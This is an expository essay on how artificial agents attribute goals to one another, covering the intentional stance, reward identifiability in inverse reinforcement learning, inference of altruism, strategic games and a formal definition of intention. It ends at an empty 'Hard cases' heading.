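# How artificial agents attribute goals to one another, and the paradoxes that result

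## What it means to say that an artificial agent has a goal

Goal attribution is judging that a system, whether a person, an animal, a company or a machine, is trying to bring about some outcome. Artificial agents are programs and robots that take in information and choose actions based on it. When several share a task or a market, they have to make such judgements about one another. A delivery robot needs some idea of where the robot ahead of it is heading. A bargaining program does better if it can work out what the other side would settle for. Philosophers of mind have long argued over whether a machine can have a goal in any serious sense. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, usually take the goals as given and ask what the agents will do. The difficulties arise where these two inquiries meet, because each agent in a group is judging the others'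 goals while they judge its own.

### Goals, desires, beliefs and intentions

A goal is about something, an outcome that may not exist yet. Philosophers call this property intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, gloss it as "aboutness", which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. The word misleads newcomers because intending to do something is only one case of intentionality. Dennett capitalized the word in *Intentional Systems* (1971) to distinguish the philosophical sense from the ordinary one.

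Suppose two warehouse robots, Red and Blue, move goods from the shelves to a loading dock. Either can carry a small box alone, but a heavy crate needs both, one at each end. Red's stored record that the crate is in aisle 4 is a belief because it represents how things are, and it is wrong if somebody has moved the crate. Red's desires are the outcomes it favours, however weakly, and they can conflict, as when Red gives high scores to both a delivered crate and a full battery but has time for only one. A goal is an outcome that Red's choices work together to bring about, so delivering the crate becomes a goal when Red's route, speed and messages to Blue all serve it. An intention is a commitment that guides further planning. Once Red has settled on lifting the crate's north end at noon, it stops considering other jobs for noon and looks only for routes that get it there in time.

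*Agents as Intentional Systems*, a page from a 1994 survey of agent theories, sorts such states into information attitudes, like belief, and pro-attitudes, which guide action. It suggests that any agent needs at least one of each. For example, if Blue knows only that Red wants the crate moved, it cannot predict which aisle Red will enter, because it also needs to know where Red believes the crate is.

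### When the description is worth giving

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argues that attributing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair it. This can hold even when the program's complete code is available, because the program's current state is usually hidden, a simulation may run a billion times too slowly, and a fault may be easiest to find by asking which false belief would explain it.

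McCarthy doubted that any general formula could pick out the beliefs of every machine. He proposed judging a whole assignment of beliefs at once. Such an assignment, B, specifies which sentences the machine believes in each of its states. A good B includes the obvious consequences of what the machine already believes, keeps the beliefs as consistent as possible, and lets them change sensibly as information arrives. Some beliefs may take the form "it would be good if ...", and these express goals. B is better when more of the machine's behaviour consists of actions it believes will achieve those goals. The machine's assertions should match its beliefs, unless B also includes a goal that involves lying. Finally, B should be economical, which is why stones get no beliefs. The machine counts as having a particular belief when every reasonably good B includes it.

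A thermostat barely qualifies as having a goal. McCarthy gave it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room be OK. It has no belief even about whether the heat is on. If its wires to the furnace are cut, a repairer may still want to say that it knows the room is cold, because that helps to locate the fault. But the benefit is small, and with simpler devices it disappears. *Agents as Intentional Systems* uses the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch described as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes people want it to. This description is coherent but not useful, since everyone already has a simpler mechanical one. Because even a light switch can be coherently described as an agent, the case for attributing a goal to a device depends almost entirely on whether doing so is useful.

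Usefulness is also the basis of Dennett's account, which became the standard one. Dennett distinguishes three stances from which a player might predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, the player would use the laws of nature to trace electrical states through the circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player would read the program and assume that each part works as intended. By 1971, the best chess machines were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. From the intentional stance, the player would work out the most rational move, given the machine's goals, the rules and the information it has, and expect the machine to make that move. This method fails wherever the machine's design falls short of ideal rationality, and only the physical stance can predict a breakdown. One person can use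 all three, taking the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

An intentional system is anything whose behaviour this last method predicts. Dennett later sorted such systems into orders, and *Agents as Intentional Systems* quotes his definitions. A first-order intentional system has beliefs and desires, but none about beliefs and desires. A second-order system has beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires, whether its own or those of others. Blue can be a first-order system and believe that the crate is in aisle 4. If Blue believes that Red believes this, or wants Red to believe it, Blue is a second-order system. There are also third and higher orders. McCarthy observed that the machines of the 1970s rarely had beliefs about beliefs, although any program that must get information or help from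 other machines would need them.

### Is the goal only in the observer's description?

An obvious objection is that this account of goals describes the observer, not the agent. Dennett invited it by writing that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) presses the objection with the example of a lectern. If we assume that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, the intentional stance correctly predicts that it will stay put. If that is enough for a lectern to have goals, then everything has goals. The reply is that the attribution yields no new prediction, because people already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

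That answer seems to make goals depend on human ignorance. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict human beings particle by particle, as an engineer predicts a thermostat, and asked whether people would then have no beliefs from the Martian point of view. Dennett replies that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, the Martians can predict every movement of the fingers on the telephone. But they miss something if they do not see that countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

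*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a verbatim list, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, 900 dots might be arranged in ten rows, with ten black dots alternating with ten white ones and some random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the alternation and listing the errors takes far fewer bits when the errors are few, but the saving shrinks to nothing as they multiply. Attributing a goal can shorten the description of behaviour in the same way. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule, and a large enough arrangement of cells could in principle play chess. Someone who recognised the chess player in the grid could predict its next state by looking for White's best move, while anyone else would have to compute a few trillion cells through a few hundred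 thousand steps.

Jerry Fodor, a stronger realist, held that beliefs are real only if the pattern visible from outside reflects structures in the head, which he took to be sentences in a language of thought. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a better pattern and replace talk of beliefs altogether. Richard Rorty, by contrast, held that the pattern is in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett replies that people can get rich by betting on the patterns of everyday psychology, whereas astrologers can get rich only by selling the patterns they describe. Dennett calls his own position mild realism, and he concedes that two different attributions may predict an individual's behavior about equally well, with no deeper fact to decide between them.

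Mild realism seems enough to justify saying that an artificial agent such as Red has a goal, but Fodor's demand still has some force. Attributing a goal to Red involves predicting its future behavior, and an account that compresses its past routes well may fail as soon as somebody rearranges the shelves. Knowing the mechanism that produced those routes would give us a reason to expect the pattern to last or to break down.

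The other half of the complaint is that a machine's goals are borrowed from its designer. Dennett's best reply again uses the thermostat. In its simplest form, the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about heat. Dennett then adds an eye that can spot shivering occupants, an ear, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt, until in practice only one reading of its states makes sense. By then it matters little who wired it up. The complaint is therefore right about the simplest devices and mostly wrong about elaborate ones, with many actual robots somewhere in between.

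### Attribution inside a team of machines

*Intentional State-Ascription in Multi-Agent Systems* (Horn, Hallin et al., 2013) argues that machines, like humans, can attribute goals to each other. Its example is a fleet of unmanned underwater vehicles at the University of Idaho that work together on missions such as finding mine-like objects. The vehicles exchange 13-bit messages in a purpose-built language called AUVish. Each message gives the sender's identity, role in the fleet and current task. A vehicle can also request permission to broadcast a longer message of 32 bytes, for instance about an object's location.

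Vehicles make mistakes and messages get lost, so a receiver has to separate the facts it has from what the sender believes. When a message fails to arrive, a reasoning module can substitute the message that the vehicle expected. Horn and colleagues conclude from this, and from each vehicle's need for information that the others hold, that the vehicles adopt the intentional stance toward one another and toward themselves. They also address the objection that any meaning in the vehicles' messages is borrowed from their designers. They argue that a silicon copy of a human brain would have a designer too, and that denying it beliefs for that reason would beg the question. This argument does show that having a designer doesn't rule out having beliefs, but it doesn't show that a 13-bit message expresses one.

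The conclusion about mutual attribution is also a little hasty. A vehicle that stores "vehicle 2 reported an object here" separately from "there is an object here" has a record of a report, which need not be a belief about a belief. A sharper test would be a case where vehicle 3 has established that the spot is empty but still expects vehicle 2 to inspect it, because vehicle 2 has not found out. That prediction would depend on vehicle 2's false belief, so second-order attribution would help explain it. Filling in lost messages is closer to this than checking for errors is, because it requires some model of what the sender would have sent.

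### When the judge is also judged

An agent that attributes goals to others in its group differs from an engineer observing from outside, because the others also model the agent. A chess player predicting a computer's move likewise has to account for the computer's model of the player. Dennett notes that the prediction may depend on whether the computer has information about the player's inability to see four moves ahead.

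Judging that an agent has a goal can also affect whether it pursues that goal. If Blue decides that Red is going for the crate, Blue goes there too, and its arrival gives Red a reason to carry on. A prediction can also lead an agent to act against it. McCarthy imagined robots living inside the Game of Life who know the rule of their world and its starting state. They still could not compute their future in advance by a method that worked for every arrangement of cells, because a robot with such a method could predict its own next act and then do something else. McCarthy concluded, without proof, that a successful robot in such a world would have to attribute purposes and beliefs to other robots, even though it knew the world's physics completely.

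It may also be unclear how many agents there are. Horn and colleagues count both the Idaho fleet and each vehicle in it as agents, so an outsider could reasonably model the fleet as one agent or several.

People call several different problems in this area paradoxes, and the remedies differ. Sometimes the evidence fits more than one answer. Red's run down aisle 4 fits the goal of moving the crate as well as it fits the goal of reaching the charger behind it. This ambiguity involves no contradiction, and more evidence may help. Sometimes each step of the reasoning is sound but the steps never end, because Blue's best choice depends on what Red expects Blue to do, which depends on what Red thinks Blue expects of Red. An outright contradiction is worse than either. If Blue can read Red's forecast of Blue's next move and always does the opposite, any forecast Red issues will be false, and neither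 more data nor more computing power will produce a true one.

### Two games

Two small games illustrate why attribution matters. In each game, Red and Blue choose at the same time. Each cell lists Red's payoff and then Blue's, where a payoff is a number for how much an agent values the result. The first game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating might mean helping to clear a shared aisle and defecting might mean leaving the work to the other robot.

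| Prisoner's dilemma | Blue cooperates | Blue defects |
|---|---|---|
| Red cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Red defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Blue cooperates, Red gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Blue defects, Red gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore Red's best response either way, and by symmetry it is Blue's too. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. Mutual defection is the only one here, although both robots would prefer mutual cooperation. In a single round, better knowledge of the other's goals does not help, because if the payoffs are right, an accurate attribution only confirms that the other robot will defect.

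The other game is the stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters must work together to catch a stag, but each can catch a hare alone. For the robots, Stag means going to the heavy crate and Hare means carrying small boxes.

| Stag hunt | Blue: Stag | Blue: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Red: Stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Red: Hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Now each robot's best response depends on what the other chooses. Red does best with Stag if Blue chooses Stag (9 beats 8), and with Hare if Blue chooses Hare (7 beats 0). (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are therefore both Nash equilibria. Suppose Red believes that Blue will choose Stag with probability p. Stag is then worth 9p to Red, and Hare is worth 8p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + p, so Stag is better only if p exceeds 7/8. At exactly 7/8 Red is indifferent, so there is a third equilibrium in which each robot chooses Stag with probability 7/8 and has an expected payoff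 of 7.875.

In the stag hunt, a modest doubt about the other robot is enough to lose the crate, even though both robots rank delivering it first. The payoffs in the table are also attributions, and Red may have them wrong. If Red wrongly believes that Blue prefers small boxes whatever happens, Red chooses Hare. Blue expects this and also chooses Hare, which makes Red's mistake look like a correct prediction.

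## Why the same behaviour fits many goals

An observer unsure whether Red is heading for the crate or the charger behind it can wait to see where Red stops. Other ambiguities remain no matter how long the observer watches, and researchers have proved this for several of them.

Most of the proofs come from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores how much the agent values each action in each situation. The agent then learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for a reward function that would make that policy a good choice. This is useful because a goal should carry over to new situations. An observer who knows that Red wants the crate can predict Red's route through a warehouse Red has never entered,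 which a list of past routes would not allow.

### Rewards that fit anything

A reward function that gives the same reward to every outcome makes every action optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give this as the extreme case of the problem. If Red values every outcome at 5, running to the crate, standing still and driving in circles are all optimal. Another empty solution gives a positive reward to whatever Red does in each situation and zero to everything else.

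Occasional mistakes make behaviour more informative. Suppose Red usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a worse one, and makes large mistakes less often than small ones. How often Red takes each action then shows how much it prefers one to another. A constant reward no longer fits, because it would lead Red to choose every action equally often. The usual model makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's total value, now and later, and λ is the amount of noise.

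Even this leaves a good deal open. Write f(s, a) for the reward from action a in situation s, π(a | s) for the probability that Red takes it, and γ for the discount factor, a number below 1 by which Red multiplies rewards for each step of delay. Now pick any function v that assigns a number to each situation. Cao and colleagues prove that the following reward produces exactly the observed policy:

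f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (the expected v of the next situation after a)

Here v(s) is the total value that Red expects from situation s onward, and Red's behaviour does not constrain it. With n situations and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones because the probabilities in each situation must sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each v(s).

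In practice, the observer cannot separate what Red values immediately from what it values for the sake of something later. A reward for reaching the crate and a reward for each turn on the way there can produce the same run. Blocking the usual route can help tell them apart, because a robot that wants the crate will look for a detour and a robot that likes those turns may not. Cao and colleagues show that an observer who sees the same agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can recover the reward up to an added constant, which makes no difference to behaviour.

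### When the agent may also be irrational

That remedy assumes that Red chooses well apart from random slips. But when people judge one another, they often conclude that somebody wants one thing and does another out of haste, habit or bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the observer has to work out the agent's rationality as well as its goal.

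"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) splits an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's competence and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) = π, the policy that the agent follows. Even an observer that knows π completely cannot rule out any goal from behaviour alone, because for every policy and every reward function there is a planner that makes the two fit. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs π.

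Applied to Red, the awkward pairs look like this:

| Planner | Reward function | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Red wants nothing and acts out of habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Red does, 0 otherwise | Red wants to do exactly what it does, and succeeds |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Red does, 0 otherwise | Red hates everything it does and always picks the worst option |
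| The sensible planner, reversed | The sensible reward, with its sign changed | Red wants the crate to stay put and is perfectly wrong about how to achieve that |

All four look absurd, but preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, which is about as general a version of Occam's razor as anyone has. Running p on R produces the policy π, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The first three pairs in the table need only a few instructions beyond that program, so they are close to the minimum. The reversed pair is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one.

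This is a problem for Dennett's defence of goals as real patterns, which relied on the fact that attributing a goal can shorten the description of behaviour. Suppose the shortest description of Red's routes is "take the quickest path to the heaviest box". A program can compute the routes this way and then add one line stating that Red's goal is to drive those routes. The absurd attribution then compresses the behaviour almost as well. Compression is good evidence of a pattern in Red's behaviour, but it doesn't identify which part of the pattern is the goal.

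Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that sensible pairs are longer than the absurd ones. A realistic account of a person has to include many details about bias. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about which choices are rational also differ between cultures, and the same person may revise them after hearing an argument. Picking one pair means adding all these decisions to the information in the behaviour. This argument is persuasive for humans but less so for a simple robot, whose program may consist of a stated goal and a search routine. The robot's sensible pair could be about as short as the absurd ones, including the reversed pair, but then length still wouldn't single it out.

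The proof has a loophole because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character and everything else is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, like reversing a sign or finding a maximum, have short programs. That seems fair, because only someone who already knew the right answer could design a language that made it short.

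Moving Red to new warehouses does not help as it did before, because a planner that is perverse in one warehouse can be perverse in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. These are beliefs about what agents are likely to want and which mistakes are reasonable. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's aims and errors. Artificial observers may agree for a similar reason. Two robots from one manufacturer, for example, may both decide that Blue wants the crate only because their engineers gave them the same assumptions.

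### Reading any system as an agent

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, reach a similar result starting from Dennett's philosophy. They treat a system as a device that receives sensor readings and produces actions, possibly at random, and ask in which imaginary worlds its behaviour would be the best possible. Each world includes a success signal that the system cannot see, and the best behaviour is whatever maximises the chance that success occurs at least once. Such a world therefore represents both what the system believes about its surroundings and what goal it is pursuing there.

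The imaginary world need not resemble the real one. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) had already adopted this standard in a related framework. There, the beliefs attributed to a system must change consistently as information arrives, and its actions must suit those beliefs, but the beliefs may be false. Allowing false beliefs is reasonable, since an agent with false beliefs is still an agent. It also makes attribution much easier, because an observer can explain almost any odd action by supposing a sufficiently odd belief.

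McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. For instance, if the system cannot succeed whatever it does, all behaviour is equally good, as it is under a constant reward. A stricter test, meant to exclude such cases, requires a world in which the system's behaviour is the only optimal one. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that the systems that pass this test are exactly the deterministic ones, those that never choose at random. For any such system, there is a world in which departing from its actual behaviour at any step would remove all chance of success. An ordinary light switch therefore passes the test, but a robot that sometimes tosses a coin to choose between two equally good routes fails it, even though the robot looks much more like an agent.

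Dennett would dismiss the "exactly this or failure" goal because it predicts nothing new, the same reason he would dismiss the lectern's desire to stay where it is. McGregor and colleagues agree that such explanations will rarely be useful, but their framework cannot yet rank one interpretation above another. They suspect the answer lies in limits on an agent's memory and computing power. They leave the case of several interacting systems to future work.

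### What two hunters reveal

With several agents, there is a new source of ambiguity even if everyone is fully rational. Suppose an observer sees Red and Blue both go to the heavy crate, day after day, and assumes that they are in a Nash equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which payoffs are consistent with this. They must satisfy two conditions:

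- Red's payoff from (Stag, Stag) is at least its payoff from (Hare, Stag).
- Blue's payoff from (Stag, Stag) is at least its payoff from (Stag, Hare).

A two-by-two game has eight payoffs. These conditions relate four of them in pairs. The other four are what each robot gets when its partner carries small boxes, and they can be any numbers because the observer has never seen either robot in that position. Freihaut and Ramponi give two alternatives to the stag hunt that fit the observation equally well.

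| Alternative A | Blue: Stag | Blue: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Red: Stag | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Red: Hare | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

In alternative A, if Blue chooses Stag, Red gets 2 from Stag and 0 from Hare. If Blue chooses Hare, Red gets 0 from Stag and −1 from Hare. Stag is better for Red in both cases and, by symmetry, for Blue, so (Stag, Stag) is the only equilibrium. Each robot can choose Stag without any confidence in the other.

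| Alternative B | Blue: Stag | Blue: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Red: Stag | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| Red: Hare | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

In alternative B, Red gets 2 from either choice if Blue chooses Stag. If Blue chooses Hare, Red gets −1 from Stag and −10 from Hare. (Stag, Stag) is an equilibrium, since neither robot gains by switching. So is (Stag, Hare), because Red would do worse by joining Blue at the small boxes and Blue gets 2 either way. By symmetry, (Hare, Stag) is also an equilibrium. There are also mixed equilibria, in which one robot always chooses Stag and the other randomises in any proportion. The danger in this game is (Hare, Hare), where each robot leaves the crate to the other. This is not an equilibrium, since either robot could improve from −10 to −1 by switching.

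The extra equilibria in B depend on exact ties. If a robot got 1.9 instead of 2 for choosing Hare when its partner chose Stag, Stag would be strictly better for both robots and (Stag, Stag) would be the only equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi's general definition requires a strict preference for the observed behaviour, which would rule B out. Alternative A is the more convincing example because it involves no ties.

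The payoffs in A and those of a real stag hunt both fit Blue's record perfectly, but the difference between them matters when Blue's partner changes. Suppose a third robot, Green, replaces Red. If Green attributes the payoffs in A to Blue, it will assume that Blue is coming to the crate whatever happens, and won't announce that it is coming too. But if Blue has the stag hunt payoffs of the earlier example, it will come only when it is at least 7/8 sure that Green will. Without an announcement, Blue may well stay with the small boxes, leaving Green to wait at the crate alone.

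Noise helps here as well. In another of Freihaut and Ramponi's examples, two players have the same stag hunt payoffs but are erratic to different, known degrees, and they choose Stag 78% and 89% of the time. Let x be what a player gains by choosing Hare instead of Stag when the partner chooses Stag, and let y be the gain when the partner chooses Hare. The two frequencies give

0.89x + 0.11y = −2.58

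0.78x + 0.22y = −2.14

The solution is roughly x = −3 and y = 1, so each player prefers to match the other, as in a true stag hunt. This excludes A, where y is −1, and B, where y is −9. The four payoffs remain unknown because only the differences between them affect the players' choices.

These equations can be solved only because the players share the same payoffs and face partners who behave differently. In general, watching Red with a single partner reveals only the average payoff of each of Red's actions, weighted by how often the partner takes each of their own actions. Even unlimited data would only make these averages more precise, without revealing the individual payoffs behind them.

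### Self-interest or concern for others

In a group, a further question is whose benefit an agent is acting for. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model this with one additional number per agent. In a group of n agents, agent i acts as if its reward were

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (the average of the other members' own rewards)

Here rᵢ is the agent's intrinsic reward, what it would want if nobody else mattered to it, and λᵢ is its altruism. This λ is unrelated to the noise above. At λ = 0 the agent is selfish, at λ = 1 it gives the others' average reward as much weight as its own, and at λ = −1 it wants to harm them as much as it wants to benefit itself.

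Suppose two cooks, Ada and Ben, share a kitchen, and Ada keeps passing Ben onions. She may like passing onions, or she may want Ben to succeed. Let x be the pleasure she takes in passing an onion, w her altruism towards Ben, and b the value of an onion to him. Passing one is then worth x + wb to her. Ben is making onion soup, so let b = 1, and suppose we can infer from Ada's behaviour that passing an onion is worth 1 to her in total. She could be a selfish cook who enjoys the task (x = 1, w = 0), a cook who cares only about Ben's soup (x = 0, w = 1), or even a cook who wants Ben to fail but enjoys passing onions enough to help him anyway (x = 2, w = −1).

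Now Cleo, who mostly makes salads, takes Ben's place, and an onion is worth only 0.2 to her. If Ada enjoys passing onions, passing one is still worth 1 to Ada. If Ada wants her partner to succeed, it is now worth 0.2 to her. In general, the value to Ada falls by 0.8w, so the observer can calculate w from the change and then x from either total.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this for a pool with one more agent than a group needs, where the observer sees each agent in two different groups. The observer can recover every agent's altruism exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant if, for each agent, changing its companions changes the consequences of its actions enough that only a constant shift in its expected future reward would fit both groups. In two-player games, three agents observed in three pairs can be enough. Under these conditions, the observer can recover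 the intrinsic rewards just as well without knowing the altruism levels in advance.

In the proof, if the observer had Ada's altruism wrong, some other error would have to compensate for the mistake. Adjusting her expected future reward can't do this, because it can only be shifted by a constant. Adjusting her intrinsic reward can't either, because the adjustment would have to be different for each set of companions. Adjusting the companions' own rewards would change their behaviour, which the observer has also seen.

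The theorem assumes that the agents' choices form an equilibrium with a known amount of noise, that each agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the situation and its own action, and that the agents know one another's intrinsic rewards. The last assumption fails if, for example, Ada hasn't yet noticed that Cleo rarely uses onions. She will keep passing them to Cleo to be kind, and the observer will conclude that she simply enjoys passing them.

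Finally, each agent must be equally altruistic towards everyone, which is probably the least realistic assumption for people. Suppose Ada is indifferent to onions and cares about Ben but not about Cleo. Passing an onion is then worth 1 to her when her partner is Ben and 0 when it is Cleo. The calculation above gives w = 1.25 and x = −0.25, so the observer wrongly decides that Ada is exceptionally kind to everyone and dislikes handling onions. An observer who saw her with a third partner might notice that the numbers no longer fit.

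### How the method performed

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the idea on simulated agents whose real rewards they knew. They randomly generated games with three players and 512 situations, and drew the players from a pool of four agents, which gives four possible groups. Their main method first estimates which policies could have produced the observed behaviour, then favours rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal. On a scale where random guessing would give an error of 1, the error in estimated altruism was 0.024 with several groups and 0.352 with a single group and the same total amount of data. The error in the intrinsic rewards was about seven times as large with one group as with several.

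Their other method did well even with one group, with an altruism error of 0.059 compared with 0.040 with several. It assumes that the agents are in a noisy equilibrium, which was true of the simulated agents. This correct assumption about how the agents choose gave the method much of the benefit that the main method got from extra groups, roughly as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The advantage was less reliable in games with four players, and real agents may not fit the assumption as well.

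A second experiment tested whether the inferred goals were good enough for an agent to use in helping someone. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs in a small kitchen modelled on the video game *Overcooked*. One got a reward for delivering dishes, one for cooking them, and one for both. All three were selfish or slightly antisocial. After learning from their behaviour, an artificial helper took one chef's place. The experimenters could set the helper's altruism to any level, but the helper had to rely on its own estimate of the remaining chef's goals.

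When the helper had learned from all three pairs, the remaining chef did almost as well as with an ideal helper that knew the true rewards. The average shortfall was 0.025, compared with 0.330 when the same method learned from only one pair. An existing method called MAMQL, which also learned from one pair, had a shortfall of 0.450. Making the MAMQL helper more altruistic did not improve the chef's results and sometimes worsened them, because the helper put more effort into a goal that the chef did not have.

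### How much does an observer need to know?

Varying the partners or the environment works when the agents keep the same goals and their mistakes are of a known kind. Both steps still need normative assumptions. Each of the successful methods above has one built in, usually that agents choose better actions more often. That assumption seems reasonable for most working robots, but it is weakest for an agent with a systematic bias, because its repeated mistakes look like preferences.

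Another response, from Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, is that an observer needs only strategic identifiability, which means knowing enough about another agent's reward to choose well when dealing with it. They study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. Two estimates of the follower's reward are equally good if the leader would choose equally good policies based on them, even if the numbers in them are quite different.

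Passive observation can fail to meet even this standard. Suppose that Red, the leader, makes a share q of its trips through aisle 1 and the rest through aisle 2, and wants Blue to come and help. If Blue prefers to come when Red favours aisle 1, coming is worth q − 1/2 more to Blue than staying away. If Blue prefers to come when Red favours aisle 2, coming is worth 1/2 − q more. Red has always split its trips equally, so both differences are zero and Blue comes half the time whichever aisle it prefers. If Red now uses only aisle 1, Blue might come on 88% of trips or on only 12% (for a moderate amount of noise in Blue's choices), and Red could not have learned which from any record of their past. Bergerault and colleagues construct a pair of games like this for any fixed policy the leader might have followed. They prove that no method of learning from that policy alone can guarantee a better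 than even chance of avoiding a substantial loss.

Red can address this by experimenting, for instance by using mostly aisle 1 for a week. Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm experiments systematically by repeatedly choosing the policy whose responses should reveal the most about what is still uncertain. The expected loss from acting on its estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the loss takes about four times as much data. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better in the hardest cases. In a simulated contest between wildlife rangers and poachers, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative, including some that learned from rangers who were already playing an equilibrium strategy.

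This is a more practical standard than full knowledge of a goal, but the guarantees so far cover only two players who make a single choice in each round. They also require the follower to respond honestly to each policy. A poacher who realised that the patrols were experiments might put up with a few poor days to mislead the rangers.

Strategic identifiability also works better for predicting an agent than for helping it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, Blue wants the opposite of what it seems to want and always chooses the worst action for getting it. A rival who believed this would predict the same actions as a rival with the sensible view, so the mistake would do the rival no harm. The same is true of a partner who only needs to know whether Blue will turn up at the crate. But a robot that believed it and wanted to help Blue would act on the reversed goal and hide the crate.

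## Telling an intended harm from a side effect or an accident

Suppose Red stops in aisle 4, and Blue, stuck behind it, reaches the dock late. Blue's lateness is intended if it was part of Red's reason for stopping, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. It is a foreseen side effect if Red expected it but stopped for other reasons. It is an accident if Red did not expect it, or if Red stopped involuntarily, say because a wheel jammed.

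Blue is equally late in all these cases. The cases differ in what Red would have done in other circumstances, which is hard to define precisely. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes agreement on a formal definition of intention in AI as an open problem, and cites a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems that called the attempt "the road to hell".

### A test for intended outcomes

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some alternative action would make the alternative just as good for the agent.

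For example, Red can stop in the aisle, which uses 1 unit of battery, or pull into a side bay, which uses none and lets Blue pass. In one version, unloading a box in the aisle is worth 10 to Red, and it doesn't care about Blue. In the other, Red has no box, but it gets a bonus worth 10 if Blue is late.

| Red's reason for stopping | Red stops | Red uses the bay | Red uses the bay, but a fallen pallet delays Blue anyway |
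|---|---|---|---|
| To unload a box | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| To win the bonus | 9 | 0 | 10 |

When Red has a box to unload, it would still stop even if the pallet were sure to delay Blue, because stopping is worth 9 and choosing the bay is worth 0. Blue's lateness is therefore a side effect. When the bonus is at stake, Red would do better to choose the bay if the pallet were sure to delay Blue. Blue's lateness is therefore intended, even though Red wants it only as a means to the bonus.

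In symbols, the condition is

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with the outcomes Y fixed, in the circumstances W, as π would have made them]

Here π is the policy that Red follows, π̂ is an alternative, U is Red's utility (how much it values the overall result), and E is the expected value according to Red's own beliefs. Y is a set of outcomes because an agent may have several reasons. If Red wants both to unload the box and to win the bonus, stopping is worth 19. Guaranteeing either outcome raises the value of the bay only to 10, but guaranteeing both raises it to 20, so Red intends both. Y must contain nothing unnecessary, or it could include any side effect. W must also be as small as possible, so that if Blue's battery sometimes fails whatever Red does, Red does not intend the lateness on those days.

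Because the expected values depend on Red's beliefs, an agent cannot intend an outcome that it does not think it can affect. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car because he is nervous and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. This condition correctly implies that Louis did not intend this death, although he wanted his uncle dead.

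### Hard cases

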